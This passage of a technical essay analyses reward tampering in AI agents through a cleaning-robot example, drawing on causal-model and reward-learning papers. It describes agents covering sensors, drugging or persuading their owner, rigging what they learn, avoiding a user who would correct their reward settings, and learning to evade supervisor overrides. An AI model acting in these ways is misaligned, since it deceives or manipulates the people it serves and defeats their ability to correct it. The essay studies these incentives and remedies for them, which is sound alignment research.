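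| Set R\* while S and θ stay the same | No action does this | It cannot | No | No |
| Change θ | Talk the owner into wanting the room left dirty | Only if R\* follows her present wishes | Only if R\* follows her present wishes | Yes, the room stays dirty |
| Change the observed signal | Cover the sensor | No | No | Yes, the room stays dirty and she may trust the reading |
| Change the estimate of R\* | Overwrite its own belief about the room | No | No, if it plans with its current beliefs | Yes, the room stays dirty |

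The entries for the signal also assume that the robot knows what covering the sensor does. The second row needs the most explanation, because do(R\* = 1) looks like an ordinary intervention in a causal diagram.

### Setting a defined reward by itself

In a diagram, do(R\* = 1) would result in a dirty room, an owner who wants it clean, and a latent reward of 1. No possible world fits this description, because R\* is 1 only when the room is in the condition the owner wants. Similarly, a couple's average age can't go up while both their ages stay the same.

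Standard causal models do not rule out such combinations. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of blood cholesterol in *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023). If we ignore the minor types, total cholesterol is the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. A standard model with all three variables lets us set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 add up to 190.

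They solve this by adding constraints, which specify which combinations of values are possible. An intervention then has a result only if some possible combination also satisfies the remaining causal equations. In one of their examples, the weather sets the temperature to 35 °C, which is 95 °F, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. If we set the Celsius variable to 40, the Fahrenheit variable becomes 104 and the patient gets heatstroke. If we instead set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the weather still sets the Celsius variable to 35. No possible combination has both values, so this intervention has no result.

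To make sense of the second intervention, we have to *disconnect* the Celsius variable from the weather. This removes its causal equation, so it can take any value the constraints allow. The only Celsius value that fits 104 °F is 40, so the patient gets heatstroke.

We can do the same for the robot by treating R\* = f(S; θ) as a constraint. Whatever happens when we set R\* to 1 depends on what we disconnect:

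| Disconnected from its usual causes | Result of setting R\* to 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No possible result |
| The condition of the room | The room is clean |
| The owner's wishes | The owner wants the robot to leave the room alone |
| Both | Either the room is clean and she wants it clean, or it is dirty and she wants it left alone |

So a real action can set R\* to 1 only by changing the room or what the owner wants, and "setting the reward directly" doesn't describe a separate action. An analysis of what the robot might do can therefore leave it out, but this provides no protection by itself, because it doesn't restrict how the robot can act on the room or the owner.

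One could object that R\* should never have been a separate node. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. The paper also says it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. A defined R\* is not logically independent, because R\* = 1 rules out a dirty room when the owner wants it clean.

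But a utility node can be useful even if no one could set it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats a utility as a hypothetical mental state that the analyst adds to a causal model to predict a system's behaviour. On this view, the node for R\* describes what the robot is trying to achieve, not a separate physical object.

### Ambiguous interventions

When we disconnect both the room and the owner's wishes, setting R\* to 1 has two possible results. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who came up with the cholesterol example, call this kind of intervention *ambiguous*.

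*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. The results conflicted because the total combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective, so raising it has no single effect. If a patient starts with 120 of LDL and 70 of HDL, a diet can raise the total from 190 to 210 by adding 20 of either, with opposite effects on the heart.

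The problem can be bad enough that no causal graph works. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for a particular set of interventions, no causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease as variables is valid, even one in which heart disease causes total cholesterol.

A latent reward can hide differences in the same way. The function f gives a score of 1 both to a clean room whose owner wants it clean and to a dirty room whose owner has come to like it. This matters only if the owner prefers one of these outcomes, as she probably does. The robot may then bring about the other, because R\* scores them equally. The same can happen within S. The robot could clear the papers off the floor by filing them or by burning them, and if f depends only on the state of the floor, both count as cleaning.

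We can remove the ambiguity by saying what stays fixed. Beckers and colleagues describe a point on a plane whose position we can give either by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), and we want its horizontal coordinate to be 4. There are three simple ways to do this:

- Keep its height the same and slide it sideways to (4, 4).
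- Keep its angle the same and move it outwards to (4, 5.33).
- Keep its distance the same and rotate it to (4, 3).

Each of these sets the horizontal coordinate to 4, but they are different movements. For the robot, raising R\* with θ fixed means doing the task, while raising it with S fixed means changing what the owner wants. We need to know which of these someone means before we can say whether an agent can intervene on its latent reward.

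Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem. On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y while other relevant causes stay fixed. Michael Baumgartner objected that if the state of someone's brain fixes whether they are in pain, nobody could change the pain while keeping the brain the same, so pain could never count as a cause. Woodward replied that an intervention on the pain should be allowed to change the brain state the pain depends on.

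On the stricter reading, nobody can intervene on a defined R\*, whereas on Woodward's, cleaning the room is an intervention on R\*. For our purposes this is largely a dispute about the word "intervention", since on both readings the robot can raise R\* only through S or θ. Beckers and colleagues say their framework in many ways formalises Woodward's informal suggestions.

### When the reward is a physical quantity

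So far, R\* has been defined so that S and θ logically determine its value. But a designer might instead use R\* to name a physical quantity that the state of the room only influences, such as whether the owner *feels* satisfied with the room.

Suppose she feels satisfied with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty, with her mood accounting for the difference. The robot never observes her feelings, so the reward is still latent. It can clean the room, or it can slip her a drug that makes her feel satisfied with anything:

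| Action | Probability of a clean room | Expected latent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Drug the owner | 0 | 1 |

The robot drugs her. The expected rewards are exactly the same as those of the robot that maximised its sensor reading. Hiding her feeling from the robot made no difference because the feeling, like the reading, has causes other than a clean room, and the robot can use them.

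This resembles wireheading, except that the robot stimulates someone else. Everitt and colleagues describe experiments from the 1950s in which researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that delivered the stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in people given brain electrodes to treat mental illness.

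The same applies if R\* is a number stored in a memory cell that the robot can write to but can't read. A program normally sets the number based on the condition of the room. The robot can raise its latent reward by writing a 1 in the cell, even though it will never see the result.

It may be hard to tell in advance which kind of latent reward a robot is pursuing. If a robot cares about its owner's feelings but can affect them only by changing the room, a clean room is worth 0.9 to it and a dirty one 0.1. A robot that cares only about the room, and prefers it clean, will make the same choices. We could watch both robots clean for years without learning which was which until one of them had access to the drug.

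MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They measure how goal-directed a system is towards some variable by asking how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is optimising some function of that variable. Suppose the robot's action gives us no further information about the owner's feelings once we know the condition of the room. Then the robot will appear at least as goal-directed towards the room as towards her feelings. The drug violates this assumption, because it changes her feelings without changing the room.

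If we counted the owner's feelings as part of S, we could avoid talking about direct intervention. R\* would again be a defined quantity, f would pick out the part of the state that describes how she feels, and no action could set R\* alone. But drugging her would then count as changing the state, which is supposed to be the robot's task, so the argument about defined quantities doesn't rule out wireheading. The first row of the table shows no harm only because f scores the condition of the room against the owner's actual wishes.

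Everitt and colleagues describe one of their general remedies as using a latent variable "outside the agent's influence". Being latent and being outside the agent's influence are separate properties, and the second is the one that protects the robot's owner. Her feelings and what she wanted last Tuesday are both latent, but the robot can now change only her feelings.

### Changing a value and changing the rule that produces it

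If R\* is the owner's satisfaction, the robot can raise it by giving her a drug that makes her feel satisfied today, or by changing her tastes so that dirty rooms satisfy her from now on. The drug changes the value of R\*, while the change in taste alters the rule that produces that value. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the value but usually none for the rule.

Kenton and colleagues add these missing nodes. In their *mechanised* causal models, each ordinary, or object-level, variable has its own mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its object-level causes. Intervening on the object-level variable changes its value but not its mechanism, whereas intervening on the mechanism variable changes how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

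They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it goes left.

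Suppose the mouse plays this game many times and learns from earlier rounds. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left in a single round after the mouse has learned to go right, the mouse still goes right. This is an object-level intervention. If the experimenter instead makes a mechanism intervention, so that the cheese is more likely to be on the left than the right in every round, the mouse eventually learns to go left.

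Applied to latent rewards, the distinction gives:

| What R\* is | Changing the value alone | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the room is as the owner wants it | Impossible | Change what she wants |
| Whether the owner feels satisfied | Give her a drug | Change what satisfies her |
| A number in memory | Overwrite the number | Edit the program that writes it |

For the defined reward, θ acts as the mechanism variable, which makes the difference between two rows of the original table more precise. Setting R\* alone is impossible, because its value would have to change while its mechanism and the room stayed the same. Changing θ is possible, and it means changing the mechanism. A change to the mechanism can also last longer. A robot that overwrites a stored number may have to do it again the next time the program runs, but if it edits the program, every later number will be wrong.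 The graph has the same arrow whether the robot tampers with the program or the owner corrects a mistake in it.

Mechanism nodes also suggest an experiment to find out what an agent is aiming at. According to Kenton and colleagues, a variable matters to an agent for its own sake if the agent still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism after we cut off the variable's effects on everything else. The mouse's position fails this test because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up.

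We could disconnect the cleaning robot's sensor from the room, so that it gives random readings, and make sure the robot knows this. We could then swap two of its controls, so that the one that used to clean the room now spreads dirt, and tell it about the swap. A robot that wants a clean room should switch controls, but one that wants high readings has no reason to, because neither control affects the readings any more. This experiment would therefore help answer Steven Byrnes, who asked how the distinction between reward as target and reward as evidence would change what code does when it runs.

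In practice, most trained systems cannot adapt after training, so they would keep using the old control whatever their goal was. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process and the policy it produces as a single agent, so we would have to retrain the robot after each change. They also assume that agents choose optimally and know about every change to a mechanism.

Their method also gives a wrong result for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the main designs for latent rewards. The algorithm finds the right causal graph but then attributes all the decisions to a single agent, because it distinguishes agents by their utilities and the human and the robot share one. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this in later work.

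### Whether tampering depends on the description

All of these distinctions depend on someone's choice of variables, and Everitt and colleagues accept that the definition of reward function tampering does too. In their grid with rocks and diamonds, two tiles count as a reward function only because the designers interpret them that way. One might therefore suspect that "tampering" reflects how we draw the graph more than anything the agent does.

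Kenton and colleagues give some support for this suspicion. They point out that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or neither depends on which other variables are in the model. If we leave out a utility, the method will label its causes as utilities instead. For example, the first cleaning robot maximises its sensor reading, which depends on the condition of the room and whether the sensor is covered. If we left the reading out of the graph, both causes would appear to be goals in themselves, and covering the sensor would look like part of the robot's task.

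MacDermott and colleagues also note that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism labels, and the causal structure is essentially the same. Yet the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version.

The choice of graph can also affect conclusions about safety. Kenton and colleagues reconsider a proposal for a system that recommends content. The proposal tries to stop the system from pushing users towards more predictable opinions by making its objective the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the number of actual clicks. An earlier diagram of this design had no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the diagram's creators, who included Everitt, concluded that the system had no incentive to change people's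 opinions.

But suppose the designers trained the click predictor on past users. If people had responded differently to recommendations, the predictor would have been different, and so would the policy that the system learned. The system may then be exploiting how recommendations change people, even though the object-level diagram contains no such path. The same diagram also fits an interpretation in which the predictions come from a separate procedure, and in that case the original conclusion could still be correct.

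Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust this kind of graphical analysis only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. A latent reward could easily break this condition. If a designer trained f on records of how people reacted to earlier cleaning robots, and those people had gradually got used to dirt, f might give dirty rooms a high score. Whatever shaped people's reactions would then have shaped R\* too, but the object-level graph would have no arrow showing this influence.

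Another example is the common actor-critic design, in which a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's objective is to predict accurately. If we draw only the critic as an agent, the world and the reward do not lie on the path from its predictions to its objective, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence either. That is clearly wrong, since the whole system acts to get reward. Treating the two parts as a single agent gives the right answer. If we draw them as two agents, we need a way of analysing incentives that covers their joint influence, which the single-agent method doesn't provide.

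These examples give us good reason to distrust a diagram that nobody has checked against the system, but they don't show that tampering is just a matter of description. If the robot covers the sensor, the floor is still dirty however we draw the graph. In the actor-critic case, one of the diagrams leaves out something the system does, and experiments could reveal the omission.

We can also test for some kinds of tampering without first labelling part of the world as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues say, somewhat loosely, that the relationship between a feature of the task and the information the reward function receives consists in the effect that changing the feature would have on that information. For the cleaning robot, we can ask how much changing the room from dirty to clean would raise the probability that the sensor reads 1:

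| Sensor | Probability of reading 1, dirty room | Probability of reading 1, clean room | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Covered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Covering the sensor destroys the relationship, and anyone could confirm this by cleaning the room and checking the reading. We still have to choose the room's condition as the feature that matters and decide how much variation to allow (a little dust on the sensor might reduce the difference to 0.7). But these decisions are about what the owner wants the robot to do, and since tampering means *inappropriate* influence, we should expect its definition to depend on them.

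MacDermott and colleagues instead try to remove the dependence on mechanism labels. Their measure of goal-directedness uses an ordinary causal graph. A system scores 0 if assuming a goal predicts its choices no better than guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. These scores are the same with or without mechanism nodes.

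The measure is less good at identifying which reward the cleaning robot is pursuing. Suppose the robot can either clean or cover the sensor, and always covers the sensor. It scores 0.69 for pursuing a high reading, as it should. But it also scores 0.69 for pursuing a clean room, because the measure gives the same score for reliably *minimising* a quantity as for reliably maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that systems that do worse than chance could be given negative scores, which would make the second score −0.69. The score would still depend on the choice of variables, and may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something missing from the graph.

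The objection is strongest against claims that an agent is safe by definition. Everitt and colleagues say that direct learning agents, which maximise the reward specified by the intended parameter θ\*, are "by definition" unable to tamper with θ\*. This is true in their diagram, where no arrow leads from the agent's actions to θ\*. It is also true of a real robot if θ\* stands for what the owner wanted before the robot was switched on. But if θ\* stands for whatever she wants at the moment, the robot may well be able to change it by talking to her, in which case the diagram is missing an arrow from the robot's actions to θ\*.

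## When the agent can change what its principal wants

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants a clean room. Cleaning works with probability 0.8, as before, but the robot can always persuade her that the room is better left alone. The expected latent reward depends on which of her wishes counts:

| Action | Judged by what she wanted at first | Judged by what she wants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
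| Persuade the owner | 0 | 1 |

The reward parameter θ therefore needs a time index. The robot cleans if it maximises the reward given by θ₀, her wish before it acted, but persuades her to change her mind if it maximises the reward given by θ₁, her wish afterwards.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice in a version of the MDP where θ changes over time and the agent's actions can affect it. When reward adds up over many steps, there are at least three ways to score each step. *Initial* reward uses what the person wanted at the start (θ₀), *final* reward uses what they want at the end, and *real-time* reward uses what they want at that step.

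Real-time reward can encourage a system to accept a low reward now so that it can change what a person wants and earn more later. In one of their examples, an AI system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer who scores it 100 every time after that. Over three steps or more, the system does best by converting him. The same happens with the cleaning robot if the room gets dirty again every night. Cleaning earns 0.8 a day. Persuading the owner earns 0 on the first day, because she still judges that day by her old wish, and 1 on every later day. Over n days, persuasion earns n − 1 and cleaning earns 0.8n, so persuasion earns more if n is greater than 5.

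Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking. They compare maximising final reward to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

### Rigging what the agent learns

The robot may also start out unsure what its owner wants and have to learn its reward function while acting on it. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can steer this learning. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. To make banking the easier aim, they assume that the child gets 10 under the banker reward function R_B and 1 under the doctor reward function R_D, whatever the child does.

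A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R, given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ determines these probabilities and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might learn. Which of these properties the child's learning has depends on what it believes about its parents:

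| Child's belief | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

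In the second row, the parents may disagree, and then the child's choice of whom to ask decides its career. But the child can't tell in advance which choice leads to which career, so it can't steer toward the one it prefers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the average of something the environment has already settled. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable, which leaves room for manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap its reward function for one that gives 1 if its own side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than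 winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and the same best policies, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. But an uninfluenceable process can still give the agent a goal that nobody intended. In the chess example, suppose that some unknown fact has determined from the start which colour should win, and that the swap changes how the coin lands instead of changing the reward function. Each observation would be as likely as before and would be followed by the same reward function. The process would now be uninfluenceable, but the agent would still swap so that it could play the side it wants to lose.

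Riggable processes have a further problem. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function, and the child knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor:

| Whom the child asks | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function it learns | Reward it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because doing so means the outcome is scored by R_B. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions will lead the agent to make one.

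They also trained agents on a grid version of the example, in which money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. One agent knew that both parents would say doctor, and it learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career half weight and went for the money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it scored −0.1, but it would have scored 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. A cleaning robot with the same flaw would avoid its owner whenever it expected her to ask for something difficult.

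### Two formalisms for the same problem

Everitt and colleagues treat the intended reward parameter θ\* as a separate variable, whereas the child's learning process has only an environment and a history. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how to translate between the two by splitting each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data about what the user wants. The environment in the learning-process formalism then corresponds to the environment and θ\* together in Everitt and colleagues' formalism, so the agent treats the user's true reward function as another unknown part of the world.

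The two papers use "uninfluenceable" slightly differently. Everitt and colleagues apply it to learning whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to the definition of "unriggable". The designs they recommend as uninfluenceable also meet the other paper's stronger condition.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey draws a comparison with treatment effects. A drug that helps as many patients as it harms may have an average effect of zero, but it has an individual effect on each of them. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's decision has no individual effect on the reward function, and in an unriggable one it has no average effect. (Carey writes "riggability" in the second case, which must be a slip.) This explains why the chess example has two readings. Nobody can observe the same coin toss both with and without the swap, so no amount of data will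 show whether the swap changed the reward function or the coin.

### Maximising the present reward function

One way to remove the incentive for persuasion is to have the agent judge the future by the reward function it has now. At time k, it chooses its action to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …,

with the same θₖ in every term. The cleaning robot asks whether tomorrow's room will be as the owner wants it today, so persuading her is worth 0.

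But tomorrow the robot will plan with tomorrow's θ. If θ changes, such an agent can spend one day bringing rocks to the goal area and the next taking them away. Everitt and colleagues show that its behaviour depends on whether it plans for changes in θ.

If the agent foresees that a change to its reward function would make its later actions serve a different aim, it has a reason to stop the change. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal it can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). In the rocks and diamonds grid, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, the agent avoids the user who would correct the settings and gathers rocks.

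The alternative is an agent that chooses each action as though it would pursue its current aim forever. Under two of the assumptions, it has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function in either direction (Claim 3). In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the special tiles. It ends up gathering diamonds partly because the most direct path from its starting square to the rocks crosses the user's square, so it receives the correction on the way. If the user had stood elsewhere, the agent would have had no reason to detour and would have delivered rocks.

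Ordinary learning algorithms differ in a similar way. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Q-learning updates its estimates as if it will be free to take the best action next, so it learns to ignore the overrides. Sarsa updates them using the action that actually comes next, so it can learn to avoid situations in which an override would reduce its reward. Evolution strategies, which search for the policy that gets the most reward, can also favour policies that evade the supervisor. However, an agent that ignores overrides will also not learn to avoid damage that changes how its actions turn out.

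Claim 3 assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning it has no direct effect on the state of the world. This is reasonable for a file on a computer but not for a person's wishes, because people act on what they want. Suppose the robot can turn its owner into someone who can't bear mess and finishes the cleaning whenever the robot fails. The room will then be clean with probability 1 instead of 0.8. A robot that judges the room by what she wants now gains 0.2 by changing how she feels about mess, even if it ignores every later change to its own aim.

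### What the principal would have wanted

The agent could instead maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had behaved in some harmless way. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent's task is to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write that reward function itself. If its task is to maximise the one that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own is pointless, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

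To build such an agent, the designer chooses a safe policy, such as staying in a cupboard. The agent learns how its principal's wishes, or her updates to its program, respond to events. It predicts what those wishes or updates would have been if it had followed the safe policy, and then acts in the real world to maximise the reward function they imply. The cleaning robot predicts that, had it stayed in the cupboard, its owner would still have wanted a clean room, so it gets 0.8 from cleaning and 0 from persuading her.

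Armstrong and colleagues prove that this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent may still want the actual reward function to be more informative about the counterfactual one, but it has no other instrumental goal concerning the actual function (Claim 5). An advantage they see over direct learning is that the agent can learn from experience how its reward function changes, provided that the causes work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. In direct learning, the designer has to specify how the user's data depends on θ\*.

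In the rocks and diamonds grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the settings, so it gathers diamonds. If the safe policy were to stand still instead, the settings would have stayed reversed under that policy, and the agent would gather rocks. It would keep gathering them even after it crossed the user's square and the user corrected the settings, because a real correction doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

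*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) acknowledges that the method is not useful if people want actual control over the agent. Its running example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. To sell more drinks, the robot gives everybody a wristband. The counterfactual remedy rewards it for serving customers who would have had a wristband if it had always checked their ID. Alternatively, staff could actually check the ID of a random 1% of customers, with the robot earning reward only for those customers. It can't tell in advance who they will be, so it has to treat everyone correctly.

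### Excluding reward gained through the principal's wishes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general method. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if that part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. The agent still aims for reward, but gets no credit for reward it gains through the delicate part.

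The agent first predicts how the delicate variable Z would develop after a default action ā. For each action a, it then calculates the reward it would get from a if Z developed that way, regardless of how a would actually affect Z. It chooses the action with the highest calculated reward.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the path, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes them and earns 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable, and the agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, it has no reason to push them and goes the long way round. If the person ends up in the river anyway, even through a random slip by the agent, the agent then plans from there and takes the short way. Similarly, a robot that treated its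 owner's wishes as delicate would not set out to change them, but if a chance remark changed them, it would plan from the new wishes.

This method also handles the case of the owner who comes to hate mess. The robot calculates as though her wishes follow their default course, so it gets no credit for the cleaning she does after it has changed her feelings.

Farquhar and colleagues show that the two previous designs correspond to different ways of predicting the delicate variable. We can treat the two reward settings in the rocks and diamonds grid as delicate. If the agent assumes they will keep their present values, it behaves like the agent that ignores later changes, and gathers diamonds once it has passed the user. If it assumes they will take the values that a visit to the user would give them, it aims for diamonds from the start.

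The method removes the robot's incentive to change its owner's mind, but doesn't prevent the robot from doing so. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By that standard, any change the robot still causes in its owner's mind is accidental. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if accidental effects on it are unlikely to be harmful, and they say that stability seems hard to prove.

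Their experiment shows what happens without it. They simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them, and treated those preferences as delicate. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, and good recommendations sped up the drift by repeatedly showing users the same topics.

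The designer generally can't learn these path-specific effects over more than one time step from experiments alone, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone must also be able to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard when it is a person's beliefs or wishes.

### Which changes of mind should count

All these designs need a standard that the agent's influence can't shift, but people legitimately change their minds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence in some situations or is too cautious to be very useful.

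A system that maximises a person's initial reward can lock them into the preferences they started with. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back if he loses interest. The problem also arises for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems which hold users closely to their past preferences will become steadily more misaligned as the world changes.

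Judging outcomes by a person's initial reward does not remove every reason to change them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that judges everything by his initial ambition will push him to become one. Even after he comes to hate writing poetry, the assistant will keep encouraging him.

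Judging the AI by the wishes a person would have had without it avoids some of this, but it discards what the person learns from the AI. Suppose the robot notices that the papers on the floor include a will the owner has been looking for, and tells her. She now wants the room left alone until she has gone through the papers. If the robot had stayed in its cupboard, she would still want the room clean, so a robot that follows her counterfactual wishes clears the papers away.

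Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that allows some influence. The AI may follow a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other improves on for some of these reward functions without being worse for others. For the cleaning robot, the scores are:

| Policy | If she wants the room clean | If she wants it left alone |
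|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Persuade the owner | 0 | 1 |

The rule forbids cleaning because an owner who wanted the room left alone would object, even if only the robot's own persuasion could make her want it left alone. It allows persuasion, which scores the same as doing nothing. If the owner also objected to being persuaded, the rule would forbid persuasion too, but the robot still couldn't clean. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings this rule permits only inaction.

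Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. If the system were showing Bob physiotherapy exercises, which he hated at first and was later glad of, the rewards could still be −100 and then 100. A formula based only on the rewards therefore can't allow persuasion and forbid manipulation. We also need to know how the change came about, for instance whether Bob had accurate information and could have refused.

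Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and doubt that there is an untouched preference to protect. People often form preferences while being asked about them. In a classic experiment, they favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran therefore want alignment research to govern how preferences develop, so that people's values stay coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, and are values they would endorse on reflection. These are sensible aims, but a designer who adopts them still has to define manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and a tutoring or therapy program with no incentive to change anyone's mind would not do its job well.

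People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler rule, while others varied more or less at random. An AI system should arguably follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it can't reliably tell them apart from the choices alone.

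Noise of this sort lets an agent rig its learning without persuading anyone. Suppose the owner wants the room clean but says "leave it" by mistake 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the robot treats her latest answer as final and decides when to stop asking, it can ask up to ten times and stop as soon as she says "leave it". The probability that it gets that answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the robot instead treated every answer as evidence and knew how often she makes mistakes, it could not expect to shift its conclusion by choosing when to stop.

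## When the agent can change the evidence or its own beliefs

A robot that knows how often its owner misspeaks can't expect to change its conclusion by asking her again. Nor can it expect to do so by covering a sensor, provided it remembers covering it. paul_dfr argued on roughly these grounds that an agent with a latent reward would leave its signal alone, because tampering would only add noise to its evidence. The argument works for an agent that remembers what it did, judges the future by its present beliefs, and is the only one acting on the signal. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may gain from false evidence.

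### Forgetting the covered sensor

Suppose the cleaning robot returns after a day away and thinks the room is clean with probability 0.2. It can read the sensor as it is, or cover it first so that it reads 1:

| What the robot does | Reading | Probability of the reading | Belief that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the uncovered sensor | 1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Reads the uncovered sensor | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
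| Covers it and remembers | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Covers it and forgets | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

An honest reading moves the robot's belief up or down, but the average is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2, which is where it started. In general, if a is what the agent did and e is the evidence it then receives,

Σ_e P(e | a) · P(clean | e, a) = P(clean | a).

This principle, *conservation of expected evidence*, follows from the rules of probability. It requires the agent to use the true a when interpreting e. The forgetful robot instead interprets the 1 as though nobody had touched the sensor, so its belief rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

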